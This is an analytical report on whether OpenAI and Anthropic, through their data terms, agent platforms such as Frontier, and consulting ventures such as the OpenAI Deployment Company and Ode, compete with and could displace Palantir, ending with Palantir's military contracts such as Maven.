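- The lab studies records of how customers use its models, to find out which tasks matter to them.
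- The lab develops products together with a few companies and learns their plans.
- The lab sees from its own sales which markets pay well for AI.

The labs' standard contracts forbid training without permission and restrict what the labs can do with usage records. They do much less to stop a lab from learning through partnerships, and they can hardly stop it from learning from its own sales figures.

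### Training on customers' data

Kahn describes the rules on training correctly. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI promises not to use customer content "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded the same opt-in rule in July 2026. It also reproduces Anthropic's commercial terms, under which "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services."

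OpenAI's promise is broader than Anthropic's. OpenAI would break it by mining customers' prompts for product ideas, even if it never trained a model on them. Anthropic's promise covers only training. Anthropic also treats customer content as confidential, which should rule out most other uses, but that protection is less specific.

Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer can join the Development Partner Program by changing a setting. Anthropic may then use whatever the customer submits in connection with its products and services, including to train models. This permission goes well beyond training, so a company would want to know which of its administrators can change the setting.

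The promise doesn't prove that the labs comply, but Kahn found no evidence that either had broken it, and Karp has not produced any. A lab that broke it would risk a large part of its revenue for the contents of some customers' prompts. Customers can also check a little more than Karp implied. OpenAI provides an independent auditor's report on its security once a year on request. Its data processing terms also allow customers a yearly audit at their own expense, although OpenAI may offer a summary of existing reports instead. These audits cover security and personal data, and would probably not show whether a product team had looked at a customer's prompts.

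### Who can read the prompts?

Kahn also assured readers that the leading vendors have no direct access to business customers' prompts, outputs or data, but there was already an exception when his column appeared. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 four weeks earlier. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), customers who used the model through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. Anthropic would keep them for 30 days, and its staff could review content that its systems had flagged. With every earlier Claude model on Bedrock, this data had stayed inside Amazon's systems, which had helped Bedrock pass many companies' legal and security reviews.

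The condition affected few companies at first, because Anthropic asked Amazon to withdraw the model three days later, citing a US export control directive. But the model later returned with the same condition. As of November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from these models for at least 30 days by default on every cloud platform. It says it does this because some misuse only becomes visible across many requests.

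Anthropic changed its contract to match. An earlier version of its *Service Specific Terms* stated that when customers use its services through a cloud platform, Anthropic has no access to their content there. The later version adds an exception for Covered Models and allows safety reviews of their data, even if Anthropic had promised the customer not to retain any.

Many customers objected to the data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Microsoft had restricted its own employees' use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt them. After talks with more than 100 business customers, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage controlled by the customer. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no retention.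 Anthropic also said it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will".

OpenAI had moved first, in August, when its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for misuse across related requests and shows OpenAI's staff only the type and severity of a problem. But only eligible customers can get zero retention. According to an automated summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, under standard terms OpenAI deletes data from direct connections after 30 days, and a small group of employees can read it for specific reasons.

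| Service | Does the lab keep prompts and outputs? | Can the lab's staff read them? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI directly, standard terms | Yes, normally for 30 days | A few authorised employees, for specific reasons |
| OpenAI directly, zero retention | No, apart from images flagged as possible child abuse | Only those images |
| Claude Fable on any platform, by default | Yes, for at least 30 days | Yes, if automated systems flag them |
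| Claude Fable with the zero-retention exception | No | No |
| Claude models that are not Covered Models, through Amazon | No | No |

So Kahn's statement is true of some services and false of others, including Anthropic's best public model under its default terms. This supports Karp's mildest complaint, that customers lack clear answers about where their data goes, since the answer changed several times between June and September. It gives little support to the charge of theft, because the labs keep the data to look for misuse and none of these arrangements lets them train on it.

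### What usage records reveal

Kahn also says that the labs' economic research uses only anonymised data from consumer services and direct connections. This seems right for Anthropic. One of its reports on AI and the economy analysed what Anthropic calls "a large fraction" of the traffic from customers whose own software connects directly to its models. It found that these customers used Claude more for coding and office work than people on the Claude website did. A later report by Anthropic (2026) drew on the same two sources. Neither report includes companies that reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

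The research relies on a tool called Clio, which groups conversations by topic and discards topics with too few users. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says employees using it for research cannot see raw conversations or any single customer's data. A separate version for safety work can trace results to individual accounts, but only a few staff can view those results.

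These safeguards protect a company's secrets fairly well, but a lab does not need secrets to decide what to build. If Clio showed that thousands of companies were using Claude to settle disputed invoices, Anthropic could conclude that an invoice product would sell. Anthropic says it uses Clio to understand how people use its products, and its description of the safeguards does not mention keeping the findings from staff who plan new products. Anthropic publishes some of the findings, so competitors can learn from them too.

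A lab learns even less about any one customer's work from sales figures, but they may be just as useful. A lab that charges by the token has to know how much each direct customer buys. If a start-up that sells legal software becomes one of its largest accounts, the lab can tell, without reading any prompts, that lawyers will pay for AI.

### Figma, Cursor and Eli Lilly

Kahn discusses three cases in which Anthropic worked with a company and then entered its business, or said that it would.

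The design-software company Figma has the strongest complaint. It had built Anthropic's models into its product, and Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, sat on its board. Kahn, citing The Information, writes that Anthropic was also working with Figma and its competitor Canva on Anthropic's own design tool. Krieger resigned from the board on 14 April, the day reports of Anthropic's competing design tools emerged, according to Tokenfeed's *Anthropic's CPO quits Figma's board*. Figma pulled out of the launch. The product, Claude Design, came out that month, and Anthropic says it had more than a million users in its first week (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic expands Claude Design with new connectors*). By June it had an administrator role that lets a large company impose one approved design system on all its teams, so Anthropic was clearly aiming at professionals as well as amateurs.

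Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, reportedly said at a private event that Anthropic was "not consistently candid in their communications" about how far the tool would go. In the published accounts, he accuses Anthropic of misleading a partner, but not of training on Figma's data or copying its designs. Kahn says only that Anthropic "may" have used its access to build the product, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Still, a board member hears about a company's plans in detail, and policies on prompts don't cover what a board member learns.

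The accusation in the Cursor case is weaker, but the case is more worrying for anyone who builds on a lab's models. Cursor, a coding assistant, relied heavily on Claude. Anthropic then released its own coding assistant, Claude Code, which largely eclipsed Cursor in popularity. Jason Calacanis, the early Palantir investor, alleges that Anthropic used data from Cursor to develop Claude Code, but Kahn gives no evidence for this.

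Anthropic could see the opportunity without Cursor's data, because its own programmers could test a coding tool every day and Cursor's success was public. In *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*, Ding imagines a dashboard in Anthropic's office that shows how many tokens each coding app consumes. The dashboard is speculation, but Anthropic must have the figures in some form because it bills for those tokens.

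Krieger more or less conceded the conflict of interest. In *Popular AI apps get caught in the crosshairs of Anthropic and OpenAI*, a journalist recalls asking him how Anthropic thought about competing with customers such as Cursor. Krieger called it "a really delicate question for all of the labs" and hoped that everyone could "navigate the occasionally closer adjacencies", without promising to stay out of customers' markets.

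Ding says that Cursor reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue within 13 months and had 70% of the Fortune 1000 as customers. Its founders still chose a deal with a partner that had computing power and a model, which Ding takes to mean that they doubted their prospects as an independent company. A supplier that becomes a competitor can apparently hurt a company's long-term value even while its sales are growing quickly. That risk might matter more to Palantir's shareholders than whether anyone stole anything.

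The evidence involving the drug maker Eli Lilly is mainly the order of events. Chamath Palihapitiya, another early Palantir investor, pointed out that Anthropic partnered with Lilly and other pharmaceutical companies before announcing plans for its own drug development programme. Anthropic says the programme is meant to improve its Claude tools for scientists. Kahn writes that it is unclear whether Anthropic would sell any resulting drugs itself or leave that to a partner. Nothing in Kahn's account suggests that Anthropic used Lilly's data. The case still counts against Kahn's argument, because developing drugs is closer to entering a customer's industry than to selling it tools.

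Contracts also expressly permit some of the learning that close partnerships allow. OpenAI's services agreement lets it use customers' feedback without restriction or payment. If a design partner explains which features its claims department needs, OpenAI can therefore use the idea freely, unless the partner negotiated better terms. Confidentiality clauses protect the partner's documents, but OpenAI's exempts anything the company develops independently, and a partner might find it hard to prove that a product wasn't developed that way.

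Semafor raises a similar suspicion about the engineers whom the labs now send to customers. They will return knowing a great deal about how banks, retailers and manufacturers operate, which Semafor says "looks a lot like reconnaissance" to a suspicious eye. The labs have rules for such work. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* require a subcontractor that wants to hold customer data on its own systems to submit a plan for handling it at least 15 days beforehand. But engineers will still remember what they learned about a customer's operations, such as how a factory schedules its orders, and so will Palantir's forward-deployed engineers.

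### Sacks's pattern and Nadella's worry

David Sacks thinks these cases are part of a strategy. In a post quoted in *Alex Karp is saying what every angry CEO is thinking about AI*, he listed Claude Science, Claude Security, Claude Legal and Claude Code, and said that each had expanded into a category served by companies building on Anthropic's models. He summarized the method as "Watch where value is being created, then move in directly."

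Sacks was not a neutral observer, having accused Anthropic in October 2025, when he was a White House official, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). But the products exist, and others have noticed this competition too. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic competes with the customers buying its AI models* (2026), summarising The Information, adds finance features that compete with the start-up Rogo and legal features that compete with Harvey. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* says there is "no question" that Anthropic now competes directly with companies like Thomson Reuters, which sells information and software to lawyers.

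Sacks's list of markets that Anthropic has entered supports the claim that Anthropic competes with its customers, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic learned where to compete by watching them. Programming, law and finance all involve a lot of text and well-paid staff, so any company with a good language model would probably have picked them. Sacks also leaves out the many markets that Anthropic has not entered.

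Kahn calls it "far-fetched" that Anthropic intends to enter all of these industries itself. That does not answer Sacks, who was talking about the companies that sell tools to an industry. A law firm might welcome a cheaper alternative to Harvey from Anthropic, but Harvey would not, and Palantir is in Harvey's position.

Brookings has a better reply. Shares in legal and financial information companies fell sharply after Anthropic moved into their markets, and Brookings thinks this was probably an overreaction. It argues that most law firms and financial companies will not use Anthropic's tools to program their own critical software, and will still want an outside vendor to monitor and validate it. Palantir could make the same argument about factories and armies, but only as long as the labs do not become that vendor.

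Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has a different worry. He wants companies to keep what they learn from using AI, and said at Stanford University in July that a company that is "just a consumer of a foundation model" (a general model such as GPT or Claude) may be unable to retain its value, let alone create more. On this view, a customer could lose its advantage even if the lab did nothing wrong. Suppose an insurer's staff spend a year correcting an AI agent's mistakes. If nobody saves the corrections in a form the insurer can reuse, it will have to start again when it changes models.

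The contracts partly support Nadella. Both labs say customers own their outputs. But OpenAI's agreement, with some exceptions, forbids customers to use outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products, and Anthropic's terms forbid them to use its services to train competing models. The insurer could keep its records and probably build a narrow tool for its own claims, but it could not freely use the answers it paid for to train a general replacement. Nadella also has an interest in this, since Microsoft sells software and cloud services to companies that want to keep control, although it is also a major backer of OpenAI.

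### Platform owners that enter their partners' markets

Economists have studied similar conflicts on older platforms. In *Competing with complementors* (2018), Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu recorded more than 160,000 products that independent sellers offered on Amazon, and found that ten months later Amazon had begun to sell about 3% of them itself. It favoured already successful products and was less likely to sell those that took sellers more effort to grow. Affected sellers became less inclined to expand on Amazon, while customers paid less for shipping and bought more.

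Wen Wen and Feng Zhu found a related effect among makers of Android apps in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses* (2019). When Google seemed likely to enter a market, developers put less work into the threatened apps and raised those apps' prices. They shifted their efforts to new apps and existing ones that Google did not threaten.

Amazon's behaviour looks much like the pattern Sacks describes, but it does not show that Amazon exploited private data. Sales ranks and customer reviews were public, so an outsider could have picked many of the same products. The finding about effort is encouraging for Palantir because its installations require a lot of effort.

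The comparison between Amazon and AI labs is loose. Amazon could often enter a market by ordering the same product from the same manufacturer. A lab that wanted to replace Palantir would have to build the software, connect it to a customer's systems and persuade the customer to trust it. Sellers who leave Amazon lose most of their access to its shoppers, whereas Palantir has its own contracts with customers and can offer them another lab's model.

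Other differences make the labs more dangerous than Amazon. They set the price of an input that their competitors need, and The Information reported that Anthropic's move to usage-based pricing had raised customers' bills. AI also makes software cheaper to write, so the effort of building a competing product may deter a platform owner less each year. The 3% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many of their customers' markets the labs will enter.

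### What could a lab learn from Palantir?

The Onyx example shows roughly what reaches a model inside AIP. When the operations manager asks which orders the shortage will delay, the model receives the question, descriptions of the tools it may use, the names of some object types and the data that the query returns. Anyone at the lab who could read this would see a small part of Onyx's business. They would also see how Palantir instructs a model to work with an Ontology, which might interest a competitor more.

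They would not see the conventional software around the model, which handles most of the task, or the parts of the Ontology that the request did not use. The lab might not learn whether the plan succeeded, because the deliveries happen weeks later and nobody has to send the model the results.

In practice, a lab's staff should rarely see even the prompts. Claude Opus 5.5, the best Claude model in AIP, is not a Covered Model, so the 30-day rule does not apply to it. When AIP connects to Opus through Amazon or Google, Anthropic has no access to the content, according to its terms. AWS's *Data retention* describes settings under which Amazon may keep data for safety but the model's developer does not receive it. When AIP connects to a lab directly, the lab's access depends on its contract with Palantir, which may well be stricter than the standard one.

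The retention rule could be one reason AIP does not offer Claude Fable. Anthropic allows the makers of some products built on Claude to extend zero retention to their own business customers, on terms it agrees with them. If Palantir wants to offer Fable to customers with sensitive data, it may have to negotiate such terms with a company it increasingly competes with.

Sales figures are harder to hide. If Palantir buys tokens on its own account, a lab can see that Palantir's business is growing, but not necessarily which customers are responsible. If a customer brings its own account to AIP, the lab knows the customer's name and how much it uses, and can send a salesperson to offer the lab's own agents. The lab doesn't need to steal data to do this, and Palantir could hardly object to the lab calling someone who is already the lab's customer.

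A lab that wanted to imitate the Ontology could also start with Palantir's detailed public documentation. The documentation covers much less of what Palantir's engineers have learned over many years about connecting old factory systems and getting cautious managers to cooperate. A lab gains little of that experience by supplying the model.

Anthropic's standard terms pose a more immediate risk to Palantir. Without Anthropic's express approval, customers may not resell its services or use them to build competing products of any kind, including products other than AI models. The terms described here include no promise that Anthropic will stay out of its customers' markets. Palantir presumably has the approval it needs, since Anthropic has sold through it for years. But each time Anthropic launches another tool for running agents inside companies, more of Palantir's AIP could count as competition,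 which would give Palantir slightly less leverage when its contract comes up for renewal.

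## How far do the labs' services for companies overlap with Palantir's?

Both labs now sell much more than access to models. OpenAI launched a platform for running agents inside companies in February 2026, and by July both labs had set up businesses that send engineers to customers, much as Palantir does. Their services overlap most with Palantir's in running agents and placing engineers on site, and less in modelling a customer's business and controlling what agents may change there.

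### OpenAI's platform for agents

OpenAI (2026) introduced Frontier on 5 February, at first to a limited set of customers. HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber were among the first to adopt it, and Cisco, T-Mobile and the bank BBVA had already run pilots. OpenAI's sales pitch is much like Palantir's. OpenAI says the way companies build and run agents slows them down, and that the obstacle "isn't model intelligence".

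Frontier does four main things:

- It connects a company's data warehouses, customer records, ticketing tools and internal applications. From these it builds what OpenAI calls a "semantic layer", a shared account of how information flows and where people make decisions.
- It runs agents that work with files, write code and use tools. They can run on the customer's own machines, in its cloud or on OpenAI's servers, and they keep memories of earlier work.
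- It tests how well agents perform, so that managers can see what works.
- It gives each agent an identity of its own, with explicit permissions and limits.

OpenAI also sends forward-deployed engineers to help customers set this up. They tell OpenAI's researchers where the models need to improve.

Frontier's agents can operate other companies' software, such as Salesforce and Workday. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises*, asked whether Frontier might eventually replace those products. The same question applies to Palantir, but the nearer risk may be that employees use Palantir's software through Frontier. OpenAI promises that customers can keep their existing applications, so a company could keep its Palantir contract while its employees put their questions to Frontier's agents, which would consult Palantir's software along with other systems.

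OpenAI says that in earlier work with a manufacturer, its agents cut a production-optimisation job from six weeks to one day. At an energy producer, it says, they helped to raise output by up to 5%, worth more than a billion in extra revenue. Palantir wants this kind of customer too. But OpenAI does not name either company or explain how it measured the gains, so these examples are better evidence that it wants to compete for such customers than that it competes well.

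### The OpenAI Deployment Company

On 11 May OpenAI (2026) launched a separate business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion from investors. OpenAI owns most of it and controls it. Its 19 partners include investment firms, led by TPG, and the consultancies McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini.

A typical job starts with a study of where AI could create the most value. The customer's managers then help choose a few workflows, and engineers work inside the organisation to build, test and launch the systems. They connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools, controls and processes. Palantir's engineers do much the same work, except that they aren't committed to one developer's models.

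OpenAI got most of its deployment staff through acquisitions. It agreed to acquire Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists that had worked for Tesco, Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell. In July it also agreed to buy Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir. According to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026), that deal would bring the number of forward-deployed engineers into the hundreds.

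This is still a small force. 赵, in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the Deployment Company was still choosing its first customers after the Northslope deal. It planned to favour companies with a long relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI's existing teams usually place one to five engineers with a customer for months or years. At that rate, Tomoro's 150 people could serve only 30 to 150 customers at a time, even if everyone worked on site. Palantir has several times as many customers, but its 20 largest pay so much that a competitor could hurt it by winning just a few of them.

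The $4 billion is weaker evidence of investors' confidence than it looks. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI had guaranteed the investors a minimum return of 17.5% and capped their profits. With that guarantee, they do not need the Deployment Company to beat Palantir, or even to do well, as long as OpenAI can pay.

The investors' connections may be worth more than their money. OpenAI says its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. A private equity firm can push the companies it owns to try a supplier, while Palantir generally has to win each customer with a boot camp or a pilot.

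OpenAI also expects the partnership to help it "generalize the most effective solution patterns" and take them to other organisations. This partly supports Semafor's suspicion about what the labs' engineers will take back from customers, although a general pattern is not a trade secret. If the Deployment Company does this well, some of what its engineers now build by hand will probably become standard features of Frontier, narrowing the gap between OpenAI's software and Palantir's.

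### Anthropic's services ventures

Anthropic has aimed at smaller customers. On 4 May, its *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) announced a venture with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. The venture would serve mid-sized organisations, such as community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems, that lack the staff to build advanced AI systems. Engineers from Anthropic's Applied AI team would work alongside the venture's own.

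Anthropic's announcement gives the hypothetical example of a group of medical practices. Engineers would meet with the doctors and IT staff, find out what takes up their time, and build tools for documentation, medical coding and insurers' approvals that fit into the software the staff already use. The announcement names no customers.

Fortune (2026) put the committed capital at about $1.5 billion. In July the venture took the name Ode. *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026) reports that it sends small teams of senior engineers and calls itself "Claude-first", meaning it uses Anthropic's models where it can and competitors' where it can't. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the engineering team at roughly 160 and said Ode had bought the start-up Fractional AI in May to get started. Ode has since bought a consultancy too (Hornstein, *Anthropic's Enterprise AI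 Venture Buys Consultancy*).

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms*, cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic and the private equity firm Hg planned to open a similar consultancy in London and Berlin by the end of 2026. It would mainly target business software companies, along with other white-collar industries. Neither Anthropic nor Hg would comment.

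To serve the largest companies, Anthropic relies mainly on outside firms such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC. *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put $100 million into this partner network, which had more than 100 members by July.

Anthropic's own services overlap less with Palantir's than OpenAI's do, because Palantir prefers large and difficult installations. Anthropic's partner network could matter more. If a big manufacturer pays Accenture to build a scheduling system with Claude, Palantir loses a sale even though Anthropic sent no engineers.

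These ventures seem to threaten consultancies more obviously than Palantir. Companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software, according to Fortune, and the labs are seeking the services spending. Stanciuc likewise describes the ventures as competitors to Accenture and the Big Four accounting firms. Palantir is exposed mainly because it sells software and services together, and a customer that gets good engineers from a lab may decide that it doesn't need Palantir's software either.

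### Function by function

The table compares Palantir with Frontier and the Deployment Company, as OpenAI described them at launch. "Absent" means that OpenAI described no equivalent.

| Function | Palantir | OpenAI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining data | Foundry brings in, cleans and combines data from different systems | Frontier connects existing systems and leaves the data where it is | Partly matched |
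| Modelling the business | The Ontology defines objects, links and permitted actions | The semantic layer describes how information flows and where people make decisions | Partly matched |
| Permissions and audit | Rules cover objects and actions, for both people and agents; customers can turn on a log | Each agent has an identity, permissions and limits; OpenAI promises governance but describes no log | Partly matched |
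| Trying out a change | Scenarios keep a proposed change apart from live operations | No equivalent described | Absent |
| Running agents | AIP builds, tests and runs them | Frontier builds, tests and runs them | Matched |
| Engineers on site | Forward-deployed engineers | Forward-deployed engineers, from OpenAI and the Deployment Company | Matched in kind, on a small scale |
| Choice among rival models | AIP offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and others | Frontier accepts other vendors' agents; the Deployment Company builds with OpenAI's models | Partly matched |

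OpenAI may have closed some of these gaps already. In the Frontier announcement it said that it shipped something new roughly every three days.

The late delivery at Onyx shows why the second and third rows matter. An agent in Frontier could probably find out which customer orders the shortage would delay. It could look up the raw material in one system and the production plan in another, then write code to match them to orders. If it had done the job before, its memory might make it faster. For a question like this, a customer might see little difference between the two products.

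The difference would appear when Onyx wanted to act on the answer. In Palantir's software, somebody has already defined what "reallocate material" may change, who may approve it and how each of the five outside systems receives the update. OpenAI says that its agents have permissions too, but permission to use the stock system is much broader than permission to make one specific change in it. An agent with the broader permission could enter a wrong quantity without breaking any rule. Onyx could write narrower tools for the agent, no doubt with help from OpenAI's engineers, but Onyx would then be building part of an Ontology itself.

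Palantir's advantage in letting customers choose models is easy to overstate. A Frontier customer can bring in another vendor's agent, which may well run on another developer's model. Switching this way takes more work than picking a new model from AIP's list, and the customer would have to test a different agent rather than the same one with a new model. But many companies already have contracts with several labs, and would notice the difference only when a supplier raised its prices or withdrew a product.

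Anthropic's products overlap with Palantir's less neatly. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, describes three relevant offerings: Claude Code, a programming agent; Skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can reuse, for example to prepare a customer briefing; and MCP connections, a standard way to give a model access to outside tools and data. A company could combine these to connect its systems and run agents across them, which covers part of the first row and most of the fifth. Skills are a poor substitute for the Ontology, because an agent can fail to follow an instruction such as "always check the stock level first".

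### Building a substitute in-house

Claude Code also matters to Palantir because customers can use it to write their own software, and Palantir already names in-house development as its main competition. A coding agent reads a company's existing code, edits files, runs commands and tests, and gives the changes to a programmer for review. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to send an engineer or match any of Palantir's features, since the customer decides which features it needs.

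For Onyx, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Programmers use the agent to write connections to the supplier, warehouse, factory, distribution and customer systems.
2. They create a database with tables for materials, production runs and orders, and links between them. This part is not exotic.
3. They turn Onyx's forecasting and optimisation programs into tools that a model can call.
4. They write rules on who may change what, and a log of every change.
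5. They connect a model, test the system on past disruptions and let it prepare plans for a human to approve.

Coding agents help most with the first three steps, where programmers can quickly check whether the code works. The fourth step is harder because a mistake in the rules may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. An agent also can't easily settle what counts as a delayed order when the sales and factory managers disagree. Onyx would have to maintain everything afterwards, including whenever a supplier changed its systems.

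A rough calculation suggests that speed matters more than salaries. Suppose a company pays Palantir $15 million a year, as the home appliance company does, and could build a substitute with 20 engineers at $250,000 each, or $5 million a year. Suppose also that either system would be worth $30 million a year once it worked. Apart from the $15 million, these numbers are invented.

| | Without coding agents | With coding agents |
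|---|---|---|
| Palantir's system starts work after | 3 months | 3 months |
| The in-house system starts work after | 18 months | 6 months |
| Value lost to the delay | $37.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Yearly saving on Palantir's fee | $10 million | $10 million |
| Time until the in-house system pays off | 3 years 9 months | 9 months |

In the first case, the company would be foolish to build its own system unless it expected to use it for a long time. In the second, building one would be tempting. The cost of tokens would barely change the result, adding $480,000 a year at $2,000 per engineer a month, which is roughly what Stripe allows.

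The calculation leaves out the chance that the in-house system never works properly, which is probably the main reason companies buy from Palantir. It also holds Palantir's price and speed fixed. Palantir has its own agent for connecting systems, so it could respond by installing faster or charging less. Customers would gain, but shareholders might not, because a credible threat to build in-house can reduce Palantir's fee even if no customer ever does it.

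### Have customers switched?

The labs' announcements contain little evidence that companies chose the labs over Palantir. OpenAI's most detailed example is a company whose engineers spent nearly half their time finding out why hardware tests had failed. Agents now search the logs, documents and code, and suggest the most likely cause within minutes instead of about four hours. The agents replaced manual work, and OpenAI does not say that the company had considered Palantir.

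赵 describes a similar case at the bank BBVA, whose own team had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer showed the team a new design, in which some agents check the work of others, and accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. Without OpenAI's help, the project might have become an opportunity for a company like Palantir.

The insurer AIG uses both Palantir and Anthropic, with Claude working inside Palantir's AIP if Sankar's account is right. This arrangement may be common, since Palantir's customers need models from some supplier. It is unclear which of the two companies could raise its price without losing AIG.

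A list of early adopters is weak evidence of lasting adoption. OpenAI lists Uber as an early adopter of Frontier, but Uber has also capped its employees' spending on AI coding tools. Palantir's contracts are long, so a switch away from it could take years to show, and a company that builds its own replacement has no particular reason to announce it.

### Is the labs' effort "a complete farce"?

Karp used the phrase on 10 June, a month after the Deployment Company launched. The company was still choosing its first customers in July, so Karp had hardly any of its work to judge. OpenAI itself did have a record by then. According to 赵, the Deployment Company's chief technology officer, Arnaud Fournier, had led more than 100 forward-deployed engineers at OpenAI.

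Karp complained specifically that the labs' engineers solve the easiest problems that sell tokens. BBVA is a counterexample, because credit risk at a large bank is not an easy problem, although the bank is a founding partner of the Deployment Company and has reason to praise it. His complaint about tokens is stronger, because agents that check other agents use more tokens, and a company that OpenAI controls has little reason to look for a design that uses fewer. An accuracy of 80% also means one result in five is wrong, which fits Karp's view that language models need something more exact around them.

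Ode may be moving towards the pricing Karp wanted. It hopes to charge for results, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*. If it does, its engineers will have a reason to use fewer tokens, although Anthropic will presumably still charge for the tokens they use. The labs and their private equity partners are still working out how to charge clients and hire enough engineers, according to the same report. This suggests Karp was right that Palantir's way of working is hard to copy, at least quickly.

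Analysts mostly treat the labs' effort as serious. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Deployment Company, acquires Tomoro* describes a rush to adopt the approach that Palantir popularised, and attributes it to immature AI projects and the difficulty of managing agents. The firm was less impressed by OpenAI's software. Its *OpenAI launches OpenAI Frontier, aims to be AI agent orchestrator* calls Frontier by itself "yet another agent builder and control tower tool", but says OpenAI badly needs it because the company has to sell more than models. Axios's report on Northslope gives a similar reason, that labs find it harder to win on performance alone as the best models become more alike. If so, the labs will probably keep trying even if their first attempts are poor.

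Those with money at stake in the ventures are naturally more enthusiastic. TPG, an investor, expects the market for AI services to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and Ode's chief executive, Chris Taylor, told TechCrunch that it was "pretty easy to imagine this as a trillion-dollar company someday". Palantir's own history is a better argument against Karp. Orosz (2025), in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*, notes that until 2016 Palantir had more forward-deployed engineers than software engineers. A business that depends heavily on people solving one customer's problems at a time can evidently become a software company, though Palantir took more than a decade to do so.

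Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, with the US regulator on 26 October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry, takes its main competitive claim to be about models, not services. Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic has centred its case to investors on a version of the faith that Karp called "largely religious".

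The sums fit this reading. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Parekh reports that Ode's three lead partners committed about $300 million each, so Anthropic's share is less than a quarter of 1% of its cash, and losing it would hardly affect the company. Anthropic could also afford to have Ode work at cost or at a loss, as long as customers bought enough tokens afterwards, while Palantir has to make its money from the deployment itself.

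## Could the labs take Palantir's government work?

Anthropic could afford to run a services business at a loss to win corporate customers from Palantir, but money alone does not get a supplier onto a classified military network. That barrier protects Palantir's business with the US government, its oldest market and still a large part of its revenue. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested that protection. The dispute pushed Anthropic out of military work, gave OpenAI an opening and forced Palantir to remove Claude from its best-known military product.

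### What Palantir holds

Most published figures for Palantir's biggest government agreements are ceilings, meaning the most an agency may order. The agency can end up spending far less.

Palantir's largest government contract is an enterprise agreement that the US Army announced in the summer of 2025, which replaced 75 earlier contracts. Its best-known contract is for the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and sensor data for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. Palantir won a five-year Maven contract in May 2024, meant for thousands of users at five combatant commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024).

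| Agreement | Published value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Army enterprise agreement, 2025 | Ceiling of $10 billion over up to ten years | Software and data services |
| Maven Smart System, 2024 | Ceiling of more than $1 billion, after an increase in 2025 | Intelligence and targeting software |
| Pentagon memo, August 2026 | Up to $244 million through 2027 | Work without competitive bidding |
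| TITAN, September 2026 | $192 million in delivery orders, combined with the weapons maker Anduril | Eight mobile intelligence stations over 18 months |
| Ammunition management, September 2026 | Award of $48.1 million | Software for the Army's ammunition |

Adding these figures could count some money twice, because a smaller order can fall under a larger agreement. The TITAN figures come from DefenseScoop's *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (2026), and the ammunition award comes from Terrill's *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* (2026).

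Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Mazol linked the growth to Epic Fury, the US operation against Iran. In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, told military leaders to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. That status normally gives a system its own place in the budget, which makes it harder to drop.

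Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or more than 340 a day. The figure shows how heavily the military relies on Palantir, but it doesn't measure accuracy. One US strike during the war hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

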